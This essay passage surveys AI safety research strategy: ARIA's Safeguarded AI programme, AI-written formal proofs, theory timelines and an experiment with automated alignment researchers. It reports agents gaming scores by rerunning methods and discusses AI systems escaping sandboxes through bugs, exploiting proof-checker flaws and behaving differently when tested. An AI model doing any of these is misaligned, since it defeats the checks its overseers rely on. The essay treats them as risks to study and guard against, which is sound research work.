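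The plan had three parts. Researchers would create languages for writing world models and specifications, and software to check the proofs. A non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page. Other teams would prepare to use the gatekeeper in areas such as clinical trials and telecommunications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported nine of these teams by April 2025.

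ARIA cancelled the machine learning part that November, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have turned down every applicant. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so many of the capabilities he had planned to fund seemed likely to be developed anyway. ARIA later dropped the second round of gatekeeper trials too.

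Nora Ammann, the programme's new director, gives two reasons for the change in her revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). AI has progressed faster than ARIA expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page adds that AI progress has falsified an earlier hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. A gatekeeper gives little protection if people can get an equally dangerous model without one.

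The programme now has two parts and will finish at the end of 2027. The £18 million went to the first, tooling, which is meant to let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs together. Its researchers are working on a common mathematical language for very different kinds of system, a database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof, ways for people to review what the agents write, and ways to decide whose preferences a specification should reflect. Much of this is still basic research. Of the 22 theory projects on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* project list, 15 are active and seven have closed, including Vanessa Kosoy's on learning theory.

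The second part, applications, now concentrates on cybersecurity. In October 2026 ARIA announced £22 million for eight projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), describes teams of typically two to four people, each team spending up to about £200,000 on computing per eight-week cycle. A team builds and verifies something for six weeks, then independent attackers spend a week trying to break it. The team spends the last week studying the results and choosing its next target.

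ARIA changed course because of timing and politics, not evidence that gatekeepers can't work. It is still unknown whether they would work for a powerful general model, and the programme no longer plans to find out. ARIA originally aimed to change the terms on which companies deploy powerful AI. It now assumes that they will deploy it without a gatekeeper, and tries to help the world cope. Ammann still hopes to extend monitors and backup controllers like those of the self-driving car to power grids and medical devices once the tools are good enough.

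### Verified software before AI

Engineers had verified some important software long before AI could help. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of a computer's memory. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that its C code always does what its specification requires. This rules out whole classes of faults, such as crashes and writing to the wrong part of memory. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some start-up and assembly code were correct. It also didn't cover timing, which attackers can sometimes use to work out secrets.

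ARIA puts the effort at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 350 lines per person per year. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof per line of C. CompCert, a verified C compiler, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. It is the kind of compiler the user wanted from the coding agent, but few software projects could devote that much work to verification.

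DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested verified software against attackers in its HACMS programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017. Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, founded the programme and led it at first. Engineers built verified components, such as seL4, into the control systems of real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. Expert hackers then tried and failed to break in, as Ammann recounts in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (SoTA Letters). This is good evidence that verification can work outside the laboratory, although it covers only a few vehicles and the human attackers of a decade ago. The programme didn't lead to wide adoption. Ammann calls formal methods "a specialist's instrument", mainly because of the time and expertise they require.

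### AI takes over the proofs

Finding a proof is hard but checking one is mechanical, so engineers can leave the search to an AI system they don't trust.

In a 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites, general-purpose language models had to write programs from 12,504 formal specifications and prove that each program met its specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. Part of the difference is probably because Dafny finds much of a proof automatically, while Lean leaves more of it for the model to write.

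The projects of 2026 are much larger than benchmark tasks. In June, Lean FRO (2026), which develops Lean, described verifying the borrow checker of the Move programming language, the part that stops programs from misusing references to data. This took 27 working days with AI, compared with an estimated five to six months without it.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, on 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on very large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes.

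1. Claude turned a fuzz test into a specification: for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check.
2. Claude wrote a proof that the compiled code meets this specification.
3. A separate program, the proof checker Rocq, checked every step.
4. If the code had a bug, Claude repaired it and wrote a proof for the new version.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the project's proofs run to 180 million lines, about 900 times as many as for the seL4 microkernel. The project also uncovered bugs that had survived years of testing. *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report by РБК-Украина, mentions one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. There are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs of that size, so testing could not cover them all.

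The guarantees are narrow, however. They cover 239 entry points, the places where a test calls the library, running on a mathematical model of Linux and one type of processor, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They also apply only to programs that do one thing at a time. Not crashing is a weak requirement too, since an image decoder that turned every photograph into a blank square would meet it.

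Google DeepMind attempted a much stronger specification in November. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how AI agents verified the core cryptographic protections of Signal's protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal and WhatsApp. The agents proved, for instance, that earlier and later messages stay protected if an attacker temporarily gains control of a device. They proved this for the machine instructions as well as the design, because many real faults arise when programmers turn a sound design into code. DeepMind's summary reports over three million lines of proof, while Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports about 6.5 million, with 1.2 million for the protocol and 5.3 million for the compiled code.

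The project took four weeks. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), human experts reviewed every specification, and the agents flagged 1% of the codebase for people to check again. The researchers also put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and in both cases the agents proved that the altered code was insecure. This was a sensible test because an empty specification would have let the bugs through, but two bugs is a small sample.

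People still have to trust some 26,000 lines of specification and machine description, according to Libnanews' *Signal*. That is nearly three times the length of seL4's code. The proof also assumes that the low-level cryptography works. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proof covers a small program that uses Signal's library for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library. The result is still remarkable. Less than six months earlier, ARIA's call for proposals had described machine-checked security for production software as a hypothesis to test.

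Some of this work is already reaching ordinary products. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes using Lean to verify new cryptographic code for Windows and its Azure cloud service. CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* reports that Harmonic said in October its Aristotle model, originally designed for mathematics, could verify C programs and chip designs. Costs also seem to be falling quickly. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool completed a verification project on Signal's protocol in half a day for under $500, while a similar task had taken three specialists five months.

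### How good are the specifications?

Cade Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that software is harder to verify than mathematics, whose rules have been settled for centuries, partly because someone must first write a specification.

A benchmark's success rate counts every program that provably meets its specification, even if the specification is useless. Suppose the coding agent proves that any program its compiler produces behaves as the source code requires. A compiler that rejected all source code would meet this specification, because it would never produce a program. Real projects can have milder versions of this problem. In early 2026 a team at Lean FRO used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. This is a valuable guarantee, but a program that copied files without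 compressing them would also satisfy it.

It is hard to find good figures on how often AI-written specifications are wrong or trivial. Without them, nobody can say how meaningful a success rate of 82% is.

The nearest evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment on 21 known bugs in which a program broke a rule. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) gives the results for Claude Mythos 5. When the model tried to argue informally that the code was correct, without a proof checker, it found 8 of the bugs from the code alone and all 21 when researchers also told it the rule. When it reviewed the code in the ordinary way, it found 11 without the rule and 20 with it.

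So the model was much better at checking a rule than at working out which rule the programmers intended. The gap probably exaggerates the difference, since naming the one rule the code breaks is also a strong hint about where to look. Some newer models could also recall most of the older bugs from their training data, but that should have helped with or without the rule.

Klein, who led the seL4 proof, and June Andronick, who also worked on it, now run the verification company Proofcraft. They warn that developers who let AI write the specifications may get a false sense of security, according to Inc. Russia. The same article quotes Will Wilson, whose company Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more faults by testing. Antithesis sells testing tools, so Wilson has an interest in the matter, but ARIA evidently shares the concern. It pays for independent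 attackers because a specification may be incomplete, a threat model may omit real attacks, and assumptions may fail once people use the software.

AI could help people write better specifications, for example by showing them strange programs that their draft allows. A person would still have to recognise that rejecting every program, or returning a blank photograph, isn't what they wanted. Ammann expects human effort to move from writing proofs to this kind of review.

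### What verified software can do for AI safety

Verified software has fewer flaws for attackers to exploit. AI can now find flaws faster than people fix them. In early November 2026, Anthropic's public ledger of flaws its models had helped find in other people's software listed 4,866 as reported to maintainers and 217 as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Ammann argues that better bug-finding helps attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders also have to get every fix installed. A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs at once, so even a cleverer attacker won't find one unless one of the proof's assumptions is false.

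However, ARIA estimates that attacks on code alone account for only 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. Most of the rest comes from attacks that involve methods such as deceiving employees or tampering with software before it reaches the user. Even perfect code would therefore prevent less than half of that cost, and attackers would presumably put more effort into the methods that still worked.

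The same proofs can help contain AI agents. A developer might run the coding agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer with no access to the test files or the network. An ordinary sandbox may have a bug that a capable agent might find and use to break out, perhaps only because that was the quickest way to finish the task. If the developer has a proof that no program can break out, the agent's motives don't matter for that danger. This is probably the most useful thing formal methods can offer AI safety in the next few years, because nobody has to understand the agent first. But the proof won't help if an operator mistakenly leaves the network connected.

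Checking tools also need to be verified. Anthropic's researchers found previously unknown bugs in the part of Linux that inspects certain small programs before the kernel runs them, and in Caliptra, a security component for chips. The Caliptra flaw could have let the chip run unverified firmware. ARIA has also invited teams to verify proof checkers. Verifying checkers will matter more as AI writes more of the proofs, since an agent rewarded for every accepted proof has a reason to look for a bug in the checker.

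None of this changes the model's goals, so an agent in a perfect sandbox could still lie to its user about other work or misuse access the user had deliberately given it.

Dalrymple suggests that formal methods might eventually affect the model itself, if developers train models on tasks that reward only code with a valid proof. A lookup table of memorised answers would earn nothing, so training would reward this kind of cheating less often. That might make models less likely to cheat elsewhere, but nobody has shown that it would. Models could also learn to exploit weak specifications, just as they now exploit weak tests. Dalrymple also expects frontier developers to use ARIA's tools to make their models better at formal reasoning, so the programme may speed up AI progress a little.

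ARIA's plan depends on models that behave reasonably well. Proof checkers let its researchers use AI without trusting it blindly, but Ammann concedes that how much useful work they get will still depend on how aligned and reliable the models are. One open question in the thesis is whether ARIA should assume that frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

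## Why may the payoff come slowly?

The verified software of 2026 relies on ideas that computer scientists had worked out by 1969. Agent foundations and most of the science of deep learning are at a much earlier stage, and extra money and people may not speed them up much, for several reasons.

### The right definitions come first

A theorem about a badly chosen definition can be true but useless. Utility indifference, for example, was a precise condition, but an agent that met it still had a reason to build an arm that pressed its own shutdown button. *Deconfusion*, an introduction to this side of agent foundations, calls the field pre-paradigmatic. Researchers strongly suspect that certain concepts have exact definitions with provable properties, but are still too confused to write those definitions down.

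ARC has similar trouble defining the "structure" that its estimators are supposed to use. AlphaZero, for example, is a network that learned board games without a training set. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determines all its weights, so in a sense that program describes all of the network's structure. But to learn anything from the program, you would have to repeat the whole training run. One of ARC's researchers suggests that a good description might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run, though this is still only a guess at a definition.

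### Some steps have to wait for others

Nate Soares, in *a note about differential technological development*, gives a toy model of why adding people might not speed up the research. Suppose aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of those years in separate five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. Forty people could finish in 25 years, and 4,000 people could finish no sooner.

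Soares uses the model to criticise safety research that also speeds up AI. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, research that brings it forward by two years leaves too little time for the work that can't be divided, even if it completes all 900 years of the divisible work.

The numbers are invented, and Soares's actual view is more complicated. He draws on the history of subjects such as quantum physics, where researchers sometimes had to grow up with a half-right framework before they could see what was wrong with it. One commenter objects that mathematics and theory are unusual in this respect, since engineering often speeds up greatly in wartime. Another replies that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet. Once someone has invented the framework, many engineers could work on it at once.

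ARC's plan includes both kinds of work. Its researcher calls designing estimators for new types of computation "extremely parallelizable", because one academic could work on transformers while another works on some model from physics. But choosing what to align a model to requires a good understanding of how ARC's methods would work, and the researcher doesn't expect to test ideas about that choice for years.

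More people can also help when progress depends mostly on luck. If a research group has a 5% chance each year of finding the right definition, it will take 20 years on average. With ten such groups working independently, one of them will find it in about two and a half years on average. But if it takes ten years to discover what is wrong with a promising definition, ten groups will also need ten years.

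### Experiments say little about the destination

Learning mechanics has an advantage here because experiments on small networks are cheap and quick, as Simon and colleagues point out. Researchers can find out within a day whether a prediction about a loss curve is wrong. But a correct prediction doesn't show that the theory will ever help anyone make a model safe.

Researchers in agent foundations usually don't have even that much feedback. The logical induction theorem is correct whether or not it helps anyone build a safe AI system, so they have to rely largely on their own and their peers' judgement. Peers can misjudge work too, and Simon and colleagues warn newcomers to their own field that conference reviewers tend to reward technical complexity and undervalue simplicity. They also advise setting benchmarks aside and judging work by what it adds to understanding. This is sensible advice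 for a young science, but following it removes one of the few measures an outsider could check.

### From simple cases to a real training run

Theorists can solve mainly two kinds of network, deep linear and lazy, and each captures only part of what real networks do. They have solved a few special cases that combine the two, but they have no general method for doing so. Simon and colleagues expect that building up to a theory of language models will take considerable time, though they hope partial theories will be useful along the way.

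Researchers sometimes have to move away from real models to make progress. After the experiments on rare outputs in small transformers, Hilton and the rest of ARC's team went back to plain networks with random weights. They learned a lot from these, but they still have to work their way back to trained networks and realistic data.

A developer would then have to use the result. In 2018 MIRI hoped to clear up enough confusion in time to "port the understanding to those who will need it", which makes this step sound easier than it probably is. ARC's method would have to record structure throughout training, so a developer couldn't simply add it to a finished model. Developers had a good reason to adopt µP, since it saves them money on tuning. It would be much harder to persuade them to adopt a method that doubled the cost of training without making the model more capable.

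### What do steam engines, aeroplanes and program proofs show?

Proponents often argue that good theories have taken a long time to develop in the past. Simon and colleagues compare deep learning with steam engines and early aeroplanes, and verified software is another example.

| Technology | Landmark in practice | Theory | Which came first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engines | Newcomen's engine, 1712 | Carnot, 1824; corrected by Clausius, 1850 | Practice, by more than a century |
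| Powered flight | The Wright brothers, 1903 | Kutta, Prandtl and Zhukovsky, 1902–1906 | Neither, by much |
| Verified software | The seL4 microkernel, 2009 | Turing, Floyd and Hoare, 1949–1969 | Theory, by 40 years |

**Steam.** *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) jokingly presents a complaint by the French engineer Sadi Carnot as a comment on neural networks. Carnot wrote that people barely understood the theory of steam engines and were still trying to improve them "almost by chance". The best engines of the time turned only about 3% of their heat into work, according to MIT News. Carnot's work led to an upper limit for any heat engine, with temperatures measured from absolute zero:

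maximum efficiency = (hot temperature − cold temperature) / hot temperature

An engine that takes in steam at 100°C and cools it to 20°C can turn at most about 21% of the heat into work. At 300°C the limit is about 49%, so engineers could see that they should use hotter steam. Trial and error alone would not have revealed that there was a limit.

Few people noticed Carnot's book before he died in 1832, and it relied on a mistaken idea of heat. *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) describes theorists and engine builders as working separately from the early 1800s until the 1850s. Later in the century, Carnot's ideas inspired Rudolf Diesel to design a much hotter and more efficient engine, as the American Physical Society's *June 12, 1824* (2009) recounts.

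The history of the steam engine supports the claim that a theory of deep learning would eventually be valuable. But steam engines had been in use for over a century before Carnot published his theory of them, and a theory of AI that arrived that late would not help with the first dangerous systems.

The Wright brothers first flew on 17 December 1903, after years of wind-tunnel experiments with different wings, according to the Royal Aeronautical Society. Theorists were working out lift and drag around the same time. This is a more hopeful precedent, since the theory came early enough to shape most of the aircraft that followed. But the Wrights could test a wing in a wind tunnel and expect a similar wing to behave in much the same way in the air. AI developers can't count on a model behaving the same way in use as it did in testing, because it may recognise when it is being tested.

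**Program logic** is the closest comparison for long-horizon research, because the theory came first. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) traces it to papers by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969. Hoare gave rules for using what is true before a piece of code runs to work out what must be true afterwards. For instance, if x is 3 before the instruction "add 1 to x", it is 4 afterwards. With enough such steps, a programmer can prove things about a whole program.

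In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) recalls that he moved from industry to a university in 1968 because he expected the research to fill his career and not to be widely used in industry until he had retired. He retired in 1999, and both expectations proved correct.

The delay arose partly because researchers had to invent new kinds of logic for features that programming languages acquired later, whereas Hoare had expected ordinary logic to be enough for the proofs. Computers and proof-finding algorithms also had to improve. Hoare estimates that the capacity, speed and cost of computers have each improved roughly a thousandfold since 1969, and proof-finding algorithms by another thousandfold, for a combined trillionfold improvement. More logicians in 1975 could not have made most of that improvement happen sooner.

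Managers in industry became interested in verifying their software because hackers were exploiting faults that no reasonable testing would have found. Many people had expected a fatal accident to persuade them, but when a bug destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the response was more testing. A serious AI accident may likewise fail to create the demand for theory that some safety researchers expect.

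Hoare also admits he was "spectacularly wrong" about testing, which he had expected to work less and less well as programs grew. He thinks it kept working because it drove careless programmers out of the profession and taught the rest to be careful. Theorists may likewise be underestimating today's AI safety methods. But Hoare's explanation doesn't fit AI well, because training against failed tests can produce a model that behaves well only when its failures would be detected.

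All three comparisons are weak evidence because people chose them knowing that the theory had worked. MIRI's abandoned project of 2017 is unlikely to appear on such a list. Simon and colleagues say that nobody should be too discouraged by the slow start, since major sciences have usually taken at least several decades. But a theory that was never going to work would also have little to show after 20 years. The comparisons show that a theory can succeed after a long delay, but they give almost no information about how often this happens. To find out, someone would have to pick a set of research programmes at their start and count how many succeeded.

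### Does a short deadline rule this work out?

*If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term*, a forum post, argues that slow research can make sense even for someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years. If a researcher is convinced that AI will probably cause a catastrophe soon and that no available approach can reduce the risk in time, near-term work is useless by assumption. The researcher should then work on something slower, in case there is more time than expected.

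To illustrate the argument with made-up numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that AI arrives late enough for a theory project to finish, and a 5% chance that the project then succeeds. Its overall chance of helping is 0.5%. If near-term work has no chance of helping, theory is the better choice. That would still be true if the 10% were 1%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on when AI arrives.

However, if near-term work has even a 1% chance of making the difference, it is twice as good as the theory project, and the arrival date matters again. So the argument holds only if near-term work is almost hopeless. The post's author doesn't believe that, and a commenter doubts that anyone could justify it, because researchers had barely begun to try the near-term options. The premise still looks weak. Even Paul Christiano, who is betting on theory himself, thinks existing methods will probably hold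 up in principle, though developers may apply them badly.

The argument also leaves out options other than research. MIRI's leaders were about as pessimistic as the imagined researcher, and they turned from research to campaigning for a halt to frontier AI development. If governments agreed to a halt, slow research would become much more valuable.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. Nobody knows how much time is left, so some slow work may finish soon enough to help, and its value depends on how it compares with the next-best use of the same people and money.

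### How could a funder tell slow progress from none?

A funder who looked only for practical uses would have cancelled Hoare's research long before it had any. But a funder could have seen intermediate results. The 1969 rules covered only a small class of programs, and by 1971 Hoare had extended them to procedures that call themselves. Each extension let people prove things they couldn't prove before.

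A funder can look for the same pattern in current work. ARC's researcher says good examples of turning structure into advice, even on simple computations, would be "a huge win", and continued failure would be "a huge red flag". This standard is useful because ARC set it in advance and an outsider could check it. New definitions and new names for old problems are much weaker evidence, unless someone can use them to prove or compute something.

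Another good sign is when a field makes predictions that could fail. Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect learning mechanics to be able to solve within a decade, including predicting the exponents of scaling laws before anyone measures them. If theorists keep explaining exponents only after seeing them, a funder should lose confidence well before the decade ends. Agent foundations has fewer tests of this kind. One exception is the conditions for natural latents, which researchers could measure in trained networks, and it would be worrying if they refused to try.

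Use by outsiders is harder to fake, though they may not use the work as the theorists expected. When Hoare joined Microsoft after retiring, he was surprised to find programmers using assertions, the statements about a program that his proofs relied on, to catch errors during overnight tests. Later, chip designers used his style of axioms to define how multicore processors behave. A funder who counted only complete proofs of correctness would have missed both uses. ARC's public estimation challenge could provide some early evidence of use by outsiders.

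How long a funder should wait depends on the kind of work. A company can already use some verified software, so it can ask for results within months. Christiano says that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. Success would take longer to confirm, because a method that worked on small trained networks would still have to work on large ones with real data. In agent foundations, nobody has offered a similar estimate of when failure would be clear.

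## If AI can soon do the research, is there any point in starting now?

A theory project that needs 20 years looks pointless if AI systems will be doing the research within two years. Human theorists may finish too late to influence the first dangerous systems, and AI may be able to redo their work in weeks.

Nobody knows whether AI will soon be able to do the research, but some forecasts moved sharply in November 2026. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, now thinks a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.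 OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The group relies mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the model of their most aggressive forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the chance of this happening by November at less than 4%.

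A forecast that moves so far in three months could easily move again. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project had pushed its superintelligence forecast back to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. By the spring, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) was moving its dates earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns against plans that work only if AI arrives that soon. Paul Christiano gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, Mowshowitz reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Christiano changed his mind partly because of what AI had done in mathematics and computer science.

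### What AI can already prove

In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten major open problems in mathematics. None was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, though OpenAI's Noam Brown added "(yet)" in a remark quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. On 8 September the company published a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, about 10,000 agents working at once took 88 hours to solve it.

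Writing the proof in Lean, so that a computer could check it, took another 17 hours. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours. Cook multiplies the proof's 166 pages by 40 hours a page, the rule of thumb for a textbook, and then by 20, assuming that a research paper takes 20 times as much work. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the 17 hours is elapsed time, during which many agents were working. Still, work that would have taken a large team years took less than a day.

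In October OpenAI released 722 math manuscripts generated by an unreleased model, which had attempted about 4,000 problems in a test. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says they cover 372 families of related results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, by the Xena Project's count. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

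Some of the results concern the foundations of computing. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* mentions a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Later in October, OpenAI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how long certain calculations must take. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs, with Lean versions, that VP ≠ VNP. This means that some easily described formulas can't be computed with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. The question, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, had been open since the late 1970s.

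Comparable examples are hard to find in agent foundations or the theory of deep learning. The closest may be a modest result from December 2025, when GPT-5.2 helped solve an open theoretical problem in statistics. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that the humans only checked the work and wrote it up.

This probably isn't because the theorems would be too difficult. A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a forum post about the mood among academics, thinks that many problems in agent foundations are either intractable or not yet well defined, so a prover has little to work on. Another commenter, a mathematician, has begun to supply problems. While writing a survey of AI safety for colleagues, this mathematician used Claude and GPT to generate more than 100 pages of open problems, arranged in eight research agendas. However,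 even well-defined problems may be irrelevant to making AI safe.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

OpenAI also announced in October that its model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Such a proof is part of one of the Millennium Prize problems. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, points out that under the official problem description, the weak kind of existence that the model established doesn't count without further properties. The Lean code can't settle this dispute, because the critics object to which theorem the model proved.

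The Navier–Stokes proof had a similar but milder problem. Anders Hansen and colleagues at Cambridge found that the Lean code and the accompanying paper contain different arguments, as Hindustan Times reports in *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem.

In both cases people could compare the proof with a statement that mathematicians had agreed on years before. Agent foundations mostly lacks such statements. One example is the problem of the agent choosing between $5 and $10. Before asking an AI system how the agent should reason about the action it won't take, someone has to list the properties such reasoning should have. The commenter who called the problems ill-defined says that writing this list takes philosophical progress, because the list describes what would follow from something logically impossible. If the list leaves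 out something important, a prover may return a definition that meets every item but is useless.

Confirming an idea can also take far longer than checking a proof. Patel, in *Michael Nielsen*, gives the example of Aristarchus's proposal in the third century BC that the Earth goes round the Sun. Athenians objected that the stars should then appear to shift during the year, and astronomers didn't measure that shift until 1838. But Patel points out that science often advances before decisive tests are possible. Most astronomers had accepted that the Earth moves long before 1838, so they must have relied a good deal on human judgement.

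### How much would faster proofs help?

Suppose proving theorems takes 60% of the effort in a theory project, and choosing definitions and judging results takes the other 40%. If AI makes the proofs ten times faster and leaves the rest alone, the project needs

0.6/10 + 0.4 = 0.46

of the original time, so it goes only about 2.2 times as fast. Even instant proofs would make it only 2.5 times as fast.

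| Proofs become | Everything else becomes | Whole project becomes | A 20-year project takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | No faster | 2.2 times faster | 9.2 years |
| 1,000 times faster | No faster | 2.5 times faster | 8 years |
| 10 times faster | 2 times faster | 3.8 times faster | 5.2 years |
| 10 times faster | 10 times faster | 10 times faster | 2 years |

The 60% is invented, and in agent foundations the share is probably lower. But the calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats choosing definitions and proving results as separate work. Theorists often learn that a definition is bad by proving something absurd from it, as they did with utility indifference. If AI could work out the consequences of a definition overnight, theorists could discard bad ones much sooner.

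### An experiment with automated researchers

Anthropic has tested AI on a kind of safety research in which success is easy to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults, including deception, flattery and reward hacking, to fix in small open models.

1. Four agents surveyed the research literature.
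2. Five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it and, once a monitoring model had approved the code, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
3. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks and rejected it if the model had clearly become less capable.
4. The agents read one another's results and tried again.

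A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. Chen and colleagues multiplied the three scores and took the cube root, so a method that closed 80%, 50% and 20% of the gaps scored 43% overall. A method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall, which discouraged agents from concentrating on the easy ones.

For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But the models followed instructions less well after each of the ten top methods, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five cases, though none of these drops was statistically clear.

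Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human method on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

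The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a better score by chance. None of the cheating produced a winning method, but these agents did little to avoid detection.

In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. So AI can already do useful work on making its successors safer, at least where a program can grade the outcome. Chen and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. In agent foundations, for example, no benchmark exists for judging a definition of "agent".

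### Unfinished agendas as instructions

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, the forum writer Vladimir Nesov argues that theoretical research can be worth starting even if people have no hope of finishing it themselves. When developers eventually hand safety research to AI, they can assign it only the directions that someone has described, and otherwise have to rely on its judgement about what to study. They can also steer the AI better if they already understand the subject, so even partial progress in the last months before the handover helps. Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory.

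The shutdown problem illustrates the idea. Soares and colleagues wrote down what a solution must do and showed how several attempts fail, though they didn't solve the problem. A future AI researcher could start from those requirements. Without them, a developer might ask for "an AI that lets us turn it off" and accept the first answer that sounded right.

The Anthropic experiment gives this argument mixed support. Chen and colleagues ran the agents 30 times starting from a human researcher's idea and 30 times without one, and the idea made no difference. But all the agents had read the human literature. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on flattery, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. A single run is weak evidence, but it suggests that a body of earlier work helps even when one more suggestion doesn't. Agent foundations has a much smaller literature, so each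 addition to it might matter more.

Earlier work can also mislead agents. About 98% of their methods for dealing with flattery followed an approach from one 2023 paper. On two other faults, agents abandoned their usual approach when a different one scored better. Agent foundations would have no score to prompt such a switch, so a wrong framework from 2026 could occupy thousands of AI researchers. One of Nesov's critics suggests giving these researchers less but better guidance, perhaps about how to check results.

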